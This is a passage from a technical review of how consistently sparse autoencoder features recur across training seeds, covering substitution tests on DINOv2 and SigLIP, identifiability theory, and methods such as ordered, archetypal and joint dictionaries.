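| Strong matches that fail | 208 | 281 | 226 |
| Sampled features that pass in all four other seeds | 50 of 640 | 211 of 640 | 368 of 640 |

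A *strong match* has a cosine above 0.7 for both the decoder directions and the encoder rows. All the pairs that passed were strong matches, but many strong matches failed, including 41% of those at DINOv2 layer 6. Counting strong matches there would suggest that 20% of the features recur, but only 12% of the pairs passed.

Three controls show that unrelated features almost never pass. In the first, Karl Li matched features with those of SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. In the second, Li used SAEs trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. These produced one pass in 2,560 pairs at half width and none for SigLIP. Li didn't train SAEs of this kind for DINOv2 layer 6. In the third, Li kept the trained SAEs but paired each feature with another feature's match, and none of the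 4,608 pairs passed.

The same features tend to pass in every seed. If every pair at DINOv2 layer 6 had the same independent 12% chance of passing, we would expect fewer than one of the 640 features to pass in all four other seeds, but 50 did. For SigLIP, we would expect about 19, but 211 did. Like the matching results for language models, this suggests that some features recur reliably while others hardly recur at all.

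Differences in dictionary size, layer or sparsity could explain why the three pass rates differ so much. Karl Li developed the test on a fourth setting, DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. Halving the dictionary raised the share to 70%, and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%. Both changes also affected how many features were active per token, so sparsity could be the cause rather than dictionary size or layer. The choice of bound matters less. At DINOv2 layer 6, the share was 7.5% with a bound of 0.1 and 16.3% with a bound of 0.5, and the order of the three settings stayed the same.

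### Predicting the result without the later layers

Karl Li also tested two rules that predict whether a pair will pass. The *cosine rule* predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71, thresholds fitted on the development setting. The *layer rule* predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25. The last row of the table counts pairs that passed the output test on one half of the images and failed it on the other, to show how consistent the test is.

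| Out of 2,560 pairs | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions, cosine rule | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Wrong predictions, layer rule | 34 | 23 | 34 |
| Different results on the two halves | 28 | 41 | 46 |

Both rules do well compared with predicting that every pair fails, which would have been wrong 304 times at DINOv2 layer 6. Most of the cosine rule's mistakes were pairs it rejected that passed the output test. The layer rule makes about as many mistakes as we would expect from the output test's inconsistency. Karl Li added the layer rule after seeing the main results, but it also beat the cosine rule on 500 new images and on a second sample of features.

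The reason the layer rule does better is less clear. A version that used only the codes, without decoder directions, made fewer mistakes than the full rule at DINOv2 layer 6 (33 compared with 42 on the new images) but twice as many for SigLIP (54 compared with 27).

The layer rule can't catch every failure, because later layers may amplify a small difference. Suvorikova and colleagues construct an extreme case with two nearly parallel features. The features share a large component that has no effect on the output. Each also has a small component that does affect the output, with opposite signs in the two features. If the small component is a tenth the size of the large one, the direction cosine is 0.98. With equal codes, the layer error is 0.04, but the features have opposite effects on the output, so the output error is 4.

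Such failures were rare in Karl Li's data. On the new images, only 8, 18 and 11 pairs in the three settings passed the layer rule but failed the output test. Only the pair described earlier still clearly disagreed on a third set of images. Most of the increase in its error, from 0.178 to 0.408, came from the single layer after the edit, and the encoder's final normalisation raised the error to 0.451.

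At DINOv2 layer 6, the output test took 1.08 seconds per pair on a data-centre GPU, compared with 0.01 seconds for the layer rule. Running the output test on all 6,144 matches between two SAEs would take nearly two hours. Karl Li therefore suggests screening pairs by layer error and using the output test only for edits whose final effect matters. If researchers ran the output test only where the two rules disagreed, they would need it for 37 to 68 of the 2,560 pairs in a setting, and 13 to 27 of the remaining predictions would be wrong.

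### Replacing one feature with several

A single match can't reproduce the effect of a feature that has split. Karl Li therefore also replaced each feature with a group of features from the other SAE, removed the group's combined contribution and scored it with the same output test. The groups came from two methods, both fitted to the original feature's contributions on separate images:

- *Greedy selection* adds up to eight features one at a time, each at its full strength, and stops when no further feature helps.
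- *Ridge regression* gives a weight to every feature in the other dictionary, with a small penalty on the squared weights. The weights can be negative.

If many features had failed only because they had split, these replacements should have raised the pass rates considerably. They barely did:

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half width |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 2,560 pairs** | | | |
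| Pass with the single match | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Pass with greedy selection | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Pass with ridge regression | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |
| **Weak matches only** | 2,048 | 1,222 | 544 |
| Pass with the single match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass with greedy selection | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Pass with ridge regression | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Greedy selection chose no features | 1,953 | 1,088 | 466 |

The weak matches matter most here because they include the features with no good single counterpart. Ridge regression made at most 11 of them pass in any setting, even though it could combine features from the whole dictionary. Most of its gains came from strong matches, which already had a close counterpart. At DINOv2 layer 6, for example, only 2 of the 41 additional passes were weak matches.

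For 86% to 95% of the weak matches, greedy selection chose no features, because no feature in the other SAE brought the contributions closer together when added at full strength. Some of these failures may be due to poor fits, since a sampled feature could be active on as few as eight of the images used for fitting, but poor fits are unlikely to explain thousands of failures.

Two calculations show that a feature can fail this test even when the other run contains closely related features. So the test results don't establish that splits are rare or that most unmatched features are absent from the other run.

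### A clean split can fail

Suppose a parent feature splits cleanly, so that exactly one child is active on each of the parent's inputs. On those inputs, the child's code is proportional to the parent's code $z$, and every child has the same cosine $c$ with the parent. We can choose a weight for each child to make its contribution as close as possible to the parent's. Since only one child is active at a time, the best it can do is reproduce the part of the parent's contribution that lies along its own direction. The part it misses has squared length $z^2(1 - c^2)$, so over all inputs

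$$\text{contribution error} = 1 - c^2$$

In the seven-feature example, $a_2$ has a cosine of 0.707 with both $b_2$ and $b_3$, so matching it to either one leaves an error of 0.5, twice the tolerance. Sparse prediction of its direction left no error, because $a_2$ is exactly $(b_2 + b_3)/\sqrt{2}$. But the contributions of $b_2$ and $b_3$ don't add up to that of $a_2$, because the two are never active together. Whenever $b_2$ is active, $a_2$ also adds some of $e_3$, and the only feature of run B that could supply it has a code of zero.

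Greedy selection would do even worse on $a_2$. If each run uses the codes that reconstruct best, an activation of $e_2$ gives $a_2$ a code of 0.707 and $b_2$ a code of 1. The contribution of $a_2$ is then $(e_2 + e_3)/2$, and that of $b_2$ is $e_2$. Their difference is as long as the contribution of $a_2$, so adding $b_2$ at full strength is no better than adding nothing. The same is true of $b_3$, so the search ends without choosing a feature. An empty selection therefore doesn't prove that the other run has no related features.

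A clean split passes at the edited layer only if $c$ is at least 0.866. By the earlier formula for split directions, two children need a cosine of at least 0.5 with each other, and ten children need at least 0.72. Suvorikova and colleagues model splitting by giving all the children the parent's direction, so $c$ is 1 and removing the children together has exactly the same effect as removing the parent. A real split's score depends on how far apart the children's directions are.

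### A shared plane can fail too

The other case is the rotated group, whose activations are spread evenly around a circle. As before, each feature's code is the cosine of its angle to the activation, or zero if that cosine is negative.

The nearest partner of $a_3$, at 0°, is $b_4$, at 45°. Their direction cosine is 0.707 and their codes have equal norms. For two such features at an angle of $\varphi$ radians, integrating the product of the codes around the circle gives a code cosine of

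$$\rho = \frac{(\pi - \varphi)\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi}{\pi}$$

At 45° this is 0.755, so the layer error is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.707 \times 0.755 = 0.93$. Replacing $a_3$ with $b_4$ is hardly better than removing it, although the pair passes a direction threshold of 0.7. With these codes, two features pass at the edited layer only if their directions are within about 21° of each other.

All four features of run B together do better, but not well enough. Their contributions are perpendicular or never occur together, so we can fit each weight separately. A feature then reduces the error by the square of its product $c\rho$. For $b_4$ and for $b_7$, the neighbour on the other side, this is $(0.707 \times 0.755)^2 = 0.285$. The two features farther away each contribute only 0.001. The best weighted sum therefore leaves

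$$1 - 2 \times 0.285 - 2 \times 0.001 \approx 0.43$$

Both groups span the same plane, but no weighted sum of one group's features can replace a single feature of the other, because a fixed weight can scale a feature's code but can't change which inputs activate the feature.

Removing all of $a_3$ to $a_6$ and removing all of $b_4$ to $b_7$ both subtract the whole point on the circle, so the error between them is 0. Comparing groups of features therefore shows agreement that we can't find by replacing one feature at a time. Grouping doesn't help with the split, since the contribution of $a_2$ still differs from the combined contribution of $b_2$ and $b_3$.

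These calculations offer one way to reconcile Karl Li's results with the reproducible subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found in language models. Two runs could cover the same subspace even if few of their features could replace one another. But nobody has shown that this is why the features in the vision encoders failed. A feature that is absent from the other run would fail in the same way, and Karl Li replaced only one feature at a time.

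A direct test would remove matched groups of features from both runs and compare the output errors with those from removing random groups of the same size. The random groups are essential because the errors agree more easily when the groups are large. If we removed every feature, any two SAEs that reconstruct well would pass the test.

### Language models and steering

It isn't clear how far these pass rates apply to language models. The vision SAEs trained on only 4,000 images, which gave about a million DINOv2 tokens, and each run repeated those tokens roughly 80 times. SAEs for language models usually train on hundreds of millions of tokens or more, and most of those discussed here have far fewer than 552 active features per token.

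The substitution test that Cao and colleagues ran on language models can't settle this, because prediction loss barely differed between good and poor matching methods. The overall loss depends on everything the model computes, so the quality of a match has little effect on it. The output error is more sensitive because it divides the difference by the size of the feature's own effect. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite an anonymous 2026 benchmark that uses ablation and substitution to evaluate matches between seeds. That benchmark is closer to Karl Li's test, but they don't report its results.

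Dividing by the feature's own effect means that a pass rate counts a feature that barely changes the output as much as an influential one. In GPT-2, removing unstable features did little damage, so a low pass rate could exaggerate how much two runs differ in the features that matter. Karl Li's results give this some support. For all five SAEs at DINOv2 layer 6, the features that passed in every seed reconstructed more of the activations' variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size. At half width, this held for only one SAE.

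The test also covers only removal. Researchers often *steer* a model instead, adding a feature's direction to its activations at a strength they choose. Karl Li chose removal because it doesn't require choosing a strength, but suggests applying the same comparison to steering.

Steering and removal tests could give very different results. If researchers steer by adding the same fixed amount of each direction to every activation, the features' codes no longer matter, and the layer error is $2 - 2c$, where $c$ is the direction cosine. A pair then passes at the edited layer whenever $c$ is at least 0.875. None of the pairs from the SAE copies with shuffled encoder rows passed the removal test, but all of them would pass a steering test with zero error because their decoder directions are unchanged.

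## When theory predicts the same features, and how training can enforce it

Whether two runs should find the same features depends on whether the activations have one correct dictionary. A dictionary is *identifiable* if any other dictionary that reconstructs the data exactly, with the same number of features and the same limit on how many can be active at once, contains the same features up to order and scale. In SAEs, decoder directions have length one and codes can't be negative, so only the order can vary.

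### How sparse data can determine a dictionary

Suppose activations have four dimensions and each activation combines two features out of many. Every pair of features spans a plane, so the activations lie on planes through the origin. If any four features are linearly independent, two planes that share a feature meet only along that feature's direction, and two planes that share none meet only at the origin. The features are therefore the lines where planes meet, and with enough activations we could find them without knowing the dictionary. This fails in three dimensions, because any two planes through the origin meet along a line whether or not they share a feature.

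Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general version. In the form that Song and colleagues use, two dictionaries of $n$ features must be the same up to order and scale under these conditions:

- Both reconstruct every activation exactly, with at most $k$ active features.
- In each dictionary, any $2k$ features are linearly independent. This *spark condition* means that no activation has two different codes with at most $k$ active features.
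- The data contain enough different combinations of features. A suitable set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ activations is sufficient.

The spark condition limits $k$ to half the number of dimensions. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so no dictionary for it can meet the condition with $k$ above 256. Stability collapsed at $k = 256$ in Lim and colleagues' runs, although dead features also contributed.

For 16 features with three active, 940,800 activations are sufficient. For 16,384 features with 20 active, as in Song and colleagues' TopK runs on Pythia-160M, the sufficient number is about $10^{133}$. Far fewer may be enough, but those runs used 500 million tokens, so nearly all of the roughly $10^{66}$ possible combinations of 20 features never occurred. Song and colleagues accept that nobody can check the variety condition for real activations, and they treat high agreement there as evidence of approximate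 consistency, not as a guarantee.

### The argument for TopK SAEs

TopK SAEs limit the number of active features by design. Song and colleagues show that they also meet the spark condition if every code with at most $k$ active features survives a *round trip*, meaning that decoding it to a vector and encoding that vector again returns the original code. If the condition failed, two different codes would decode to the same vector, and the encoder, which returns only one code per vector, could not recover both.

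An ordinary SAE can pass this round-trip test only approximately, while the uniqueness theorem is exact. For $k$ of at least 2, encoder row $i$ would need a dot product of 1 with $d_i$ and 0 with every other decoder direction, since any of them might be active alongside it. No decoder direction could then be a weighted sum of the others, but a dictionary with more features than dimensions always contains one that is. Song and colleagues list the encoder's limitations among the open questions.

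Their synthetic test comes close to the ideal conditions. They generated 50,000 eight-dimensional activations, each combining three of 16 random directions, so each of the 560 possible combinations occurred about 90 times. They gave all the SAEs the correct dictionary size and the TopK SAEs the correct $k$. Runs agreed more when the SAEs recovered the true directions better, which supports using agreement as a substitute for recovery when the true directions are unknown.

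TopK's large advantage over standard SAEs in this test is harder to interpret. The standard SAEs' mean cosine with the true directions peaked at 0.72 and then fell to 0.63, barely above the score of around 0.6 expected from two unrelated sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions. But Song and colleagues drew the codes from a normal distribution, so half were negative, and a ReLU SAE can't produce negative codes. The TopK encoder in their proof keeps the sign. If the one in the experiment did too, the gap may have more to do with signs than with how each SAE enforces sparsity.

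### Where real activations depart from the theory

**The right $k$ is unknown.** In another synthetic test, with eight of 40 directions active, recovery was best when $k$ was also 8. It fell sharply for smaller values and gradually for larger ones, so Song and colleagues suggest erring high, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. The data in this test had only eight dimensions, too few for the uniqueness theorem to apply, so only the experiment supports this advice. In a real model, the number of active features probably also varies from one input to the next.

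**The right dictionary size is unknown too.** Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 features on data with 800 true directions in 20 dimensions. The learned features had a mean cosine similarity of 0.74 with their closest true directions. Random directions would average about 0.67, so the SAEs recovered little.

**Features occur together.** In the earlier absorption example, we can't tell from the data whether the right dictionary contains the general feature $g$ and the specific feature $s$, or $g$ and their mixture, because both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* excludes such cases from its uniqueness theorem by requiring that, for every set of $K$ atoms, the codes vary too freely to fit into a few smaller subspaces.

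**Some features share a small subspace.** In the seven-feature example, two exact dictionaries have no features in common within the rotated group. The theorem doesn't apply there, because the spark condition for $k$ = 2 requires any four features to be linearly independent, and a plane contains at most two independent features. If language models represent days or colours on curves, as they seem to, the theory doesn't predict that two runs will agree on those features.

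**Training may miss the best solution.** In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 activations in 80 dimensions from 100 random directions, with five active at a time and some much more common than others. Such random directions almost always satisfy the spark condition. Ordinary TopK SAEs with the correct size and $k$ still had a mean cosine of only 0.48 with the true directions and 0.57 with one another. A different training method reached 0.81 on the same data, with less than a third of the reconstruction error, so ordinary training had failed to use some of the information in the data.

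### Three ways to train for agreement

If several dictionaries fit the data, or training doesn't find the best one, an extra constraint can narrow the choice. The table shows the reported benefits and drawbacks of three proposals. Their measures of agreement differ, so the rows can't be ranked against one another.

| Method | Tested on | Agreement without it | Agreement with it | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
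| Penalty on weights | Pythia-70M | Under 2% of live features shared | About 35% shared | About 90% of features die |
| Ordered features | Synthetic data | Mean cosine of 0.57 | 0.66 | More computation |
| Features anchored to data | DINOv2 | Mean cosine of 0.54 | 0.93 | Explained variance falls from 89.5% to 89.3% |

*Weight regularisation* adds the sum of the squared weights, times a small constant, to the loss. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* applied it to TopK SAEs whose decoder directions had a fixed length, so the penalty could shrink only the encoder rows. Features die if they improve reconstruction too little to offset the penalty. At $k$ = 40, the number of live features in one dictionary fell from 16,384 to 1,699.

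Much of the gain comes from the drop in total features from 16,384 to 1,699. Two per cent of 16,384 is about 330 shared features and 35% of 1,699 is about 600, so the number of shared features may have less than doubled while the percentage rose more than tenfold. The paper suggests that an unregularised SAE with about 1,500 features would probably learn similar ones, but doesn't test this.

The steering results need the same caution. An LLM judge found the expected change in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. But 115 of the 300 features sampled from the SAE trained with the penalty were excluded because they had no valid explanation, compared with none from the SAE trained without it. Counting them as failures would lower the 13.0% to 8.0%.

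Wang and colleagues' method, the *ordered SAE*, extends the Matryoshka idea. Where a Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the input from the first part of its dictionary for only a few sizes of that part, an ordered SAE must do so for every size $\ell$, weighted by a probability $p_\ell$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p_\ell \,\Big\|x - \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} z_i d_i\Big\|^2$$

Swapping two features now changes the loss, so their order is no longer arbitrary. On the synthetic data, the rank correlation between the learned order and the true order by frequency rose from 0.02 to 0.73.

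Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs with 4,096 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The order of the features had a correlation of almost 0.8 across seeds, compared with about 0.5 for a Matryoshka SAE with fixed sizes. The earliest features also agreed better in direction. But this advantage reversed somewhere between the first 1,024 and 2,048 features, and over the whole dictionary the ordered SAEs agreed less than the Matryoshka SAEs. The ordered SAEs also reconstructed activations slightly worse.

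*Archetypal SAEs*, the third method, restrict where a feature can point. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, first used k-means clustering to condense the activations into 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of a matrix $C$. Each feature must then be a weighted average of these centres, plus a small correction:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Here the rows of $D$ are the features. The weights in each row of $W$ are nonnegative and add up to 1, and a fixed bound limits the size of each row of $\Lambda$. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but keeps $C$ fixed. Tying the features to real activations is meant to make them differ less between runs.

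### Agreement that was there from the start

The archetypal result looks like the best of the three, with a large gain for almost no loss of reconstruction, but *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) shows that most of that gain may come from how the runs start. All archetypal runs use the same cluster centres and start with $W$ as the identity matrix, so they start with the same decoder directions. Ordinary TopK runs start from different random directions, so a study that compares the two methods is partly comparing their starting points.

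To separate the constraint from the start, Brzozowski and Chung trained ordinary TopK SAEs that began at the same cluster centres but could move freely. They used a small set of DINOv2 activations, from images of rabbits, and one layer of Pythia-160M. Agreement is the mean cosine under one-to-one matching:

| SAE | Agreement, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Agreement, Pythia | Explained variance, Pythia |
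|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| TopK, same shared start | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The shared start alone gave more agreement and better reconstruction than the archetypal SAE. Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal SAEs different random starts on Pythia and followed them for 50 million tokens. The mean maximum cosine similarity between them rose to about 0.65, compared with about 0.83 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the constraint slowed convergence in this setting.

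Brzozowski and Chung use *stability* to mean agreement between runs at the end of training, and *stabilisation* to mean that runs move closer together from different starting points. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data shaped the features. Detecting it requires measuring agreement throughout training, including at step zero.

They also found that the cosine between features can be inflated because activations often share a large average component, which remains in any feature built by averaging them. Two perpendicular features of length one end up 60° apart if we add to each the same vector of length one, perpendicular to both. The cluster centres had a mean cosine of 0.36 with one another on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2. Both fell to about zero after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average activation. Fel and colleagues report standardising their data, which would remove the effect,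 but their public code doesn't do so.

These experiments are small and use one set of training settings, so they don't prove that the constraint never helps. Fel and colleagues also ran a test whose scores can't rise just because runs agree. They made collages of four objects each and checked whether some feature's code could show if a given object was present. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAEs were right 94% of the time and TopK SAEs 81%. With 9 to 20 possible objects, always answering "absent" would score 56% to 80%, so the improvement is larger than it looks. Clustering alone scored 77%, so the cluster centres alone don't explain the improvement. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether archetypal SAEs have other benefits like this.

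A shared random start can have the same effect without any constraint. This may have happened in Gemma Scope, for which Paulo and Belrose reported a shared seed. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes starting the decoder with random directions and copying them into the encoder rows. With the same seed, two SAEs of equal width on the same model's residual stream can therefore start as the same dictionary, even if they are trained on different layers.

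Features that hardly change during training then match for no good reason. A feature that is never active gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it can keep its initial direction in both runs and have a cosine of 1 with its counterpart. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they gave ordered SAEs the same seed but trained them on two different collections of text. The order agreed almost perfectly and the mean cosine was 0.8, apparently because the later features had barely moved. Identical positions in the two dictionaries, as in Ghosh and colleagues' matched pairs, are a warning sign. With separate seeds and 16,384 features, they should occur by chance for about one feature in the whole dictionary. (Ordered SAEs are an exception, since their positions should correspond.)

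### Does more agreement mean truer features?

On synthetic data, SAEs can match the true features better than they match one another. This happened when Song and colleagues gave SAEs twice as many features as there were true directions. It also happened with Wang and colleagues' ordered SAEs, which had a mean cosine of 0.81 to the true directions and 0.66 between runs. Imperfect agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that a run has missed the true features.

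The loss for ordered SAEs can also make runs agree on the wrong features, even without a shared start. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that minimising this loss recovers the true features in order of frequency, provided that the spark condition holds and the data are exactly sparse. A small example shows that this isn't generally true. In the example, two directions have a cosine of 0.8, and each is active alone on half the inputs, with a code of 1. $k$ is 1, and the loss gives equal weight to the first feature alone and to the full dictionary of two.

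With only its first feature, the true dictionary has a squared error of 0.5, because half of the inputs get no reconstruction. With both features its error is 0, so the average is 0.25. A single feature halfway between the two directions, used on every input, has an error of 0.1 in both cases. This mixture has the lower average loss, so every well-trained run could learn the same feature even though it isn't in the data. Training would favor the mixture in the same way for a Matryoshka SAE that has to reconstruct from its first feature alone.

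Principal components are unique for almost any dataset, so two computations on the same data agree perfectly. But in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they hardly matched between different data mixtures, while SAE features matched much more often. Changing the data as well as the seed is therefore a better test than rerunning a method whose constraints allow only one answer.

Some methods may still improve agreement for good reasons. Brzozowski and Chung report in other work that fixing the dot product of each encoder row and its decoder direction at 1 improves reconstruction, reduces dead features and increases agreement between seeds. A constraint that improves reconstruction is easier to defend than one that worsens it, because better reconstruction is evidence for the constraint that doesn't depend on agreement.

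### One dictionary for several networks

Another approach avoids matching altogether by training one dictionary on several networks at once. *Crosscoders* and the method in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) both give each input a single code and decode it separately for every network:

$$x^{(j)} \approx b^{(j)} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{(j)}$$

Feature $i$ has a different direction $d_i^{(j)}$ in each network $j$ but the same code $z_i$ in all of them. The networks can have different axes and even different numbers of dimensions. If the method lets the lengths of the directions vary, the contribution of a feature that matters to only one network can shrink to zero in the others.

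With a shared code, researchers no longer have to choose a similarity measure or a match threshold. But the method imposes that code by design, so it isn't evidence that the networks agree. If the method uses TopK, a joint feature takes up only one of the $k$ places instead of two, so training can join features from two networks that often occur together but mean different things. To check a joint feature, researchers could train an ordinary SAE on each network and see whether both find a feature with the same code.

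A joint dictionary also requires every network to process the same inputs, and after an update the auditor would have to retrain the dictionary on the old and new models. Its training has a random seed too, so the auditor would still need to check whether a second joint run finds the same shared features.

### Using the network's own neurons

The researchers at Goodfire who dispute the standard account of superposition would drop the learned dictionary instead. In the autumn 2026 essay that proposed this, Cammarata argues that a network's neurons are already units people can interpret. He reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture of InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers first studied the problem, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%. The improvements didn't add neurons or change the training data.

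Tigges and colleagues followed in November with tests on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Research agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating strong activations from the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neurons. The results are strongest for large activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%. They also acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

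Using a single network's own neurons as features removes the dictionary seed, because two researchers who open the same model find the same neurons in the same order and don't need to match them. Their interpretations can still differ. Tigges and colleagues group the circuits in which a neuron takes part into a few *modes*, one for each role, and another clustering might divide those roles differently. Two researchers might also describe the same neuron differently.

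The proposal doesn't settle whether separately trained networks have the same features. Different starting weights can produce different neurons, as Li and colleagues found in their AlexNet models. Splitting also occurs between networks of different sizes. Cammarata describes small networks with one neuron for cars in general and larger ones with separate neurons for many kinds of car. Comparing those networks would take the same methods as comparing two dictionaries of different sizes.

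An auditor who follows one model through updates has an easier task. If the developer continues training from the old weights, each neuron keeps its position, so the auditor can attach the alarm to the same neuron as before. The auditor still has to test whether that neuron's function has changed.
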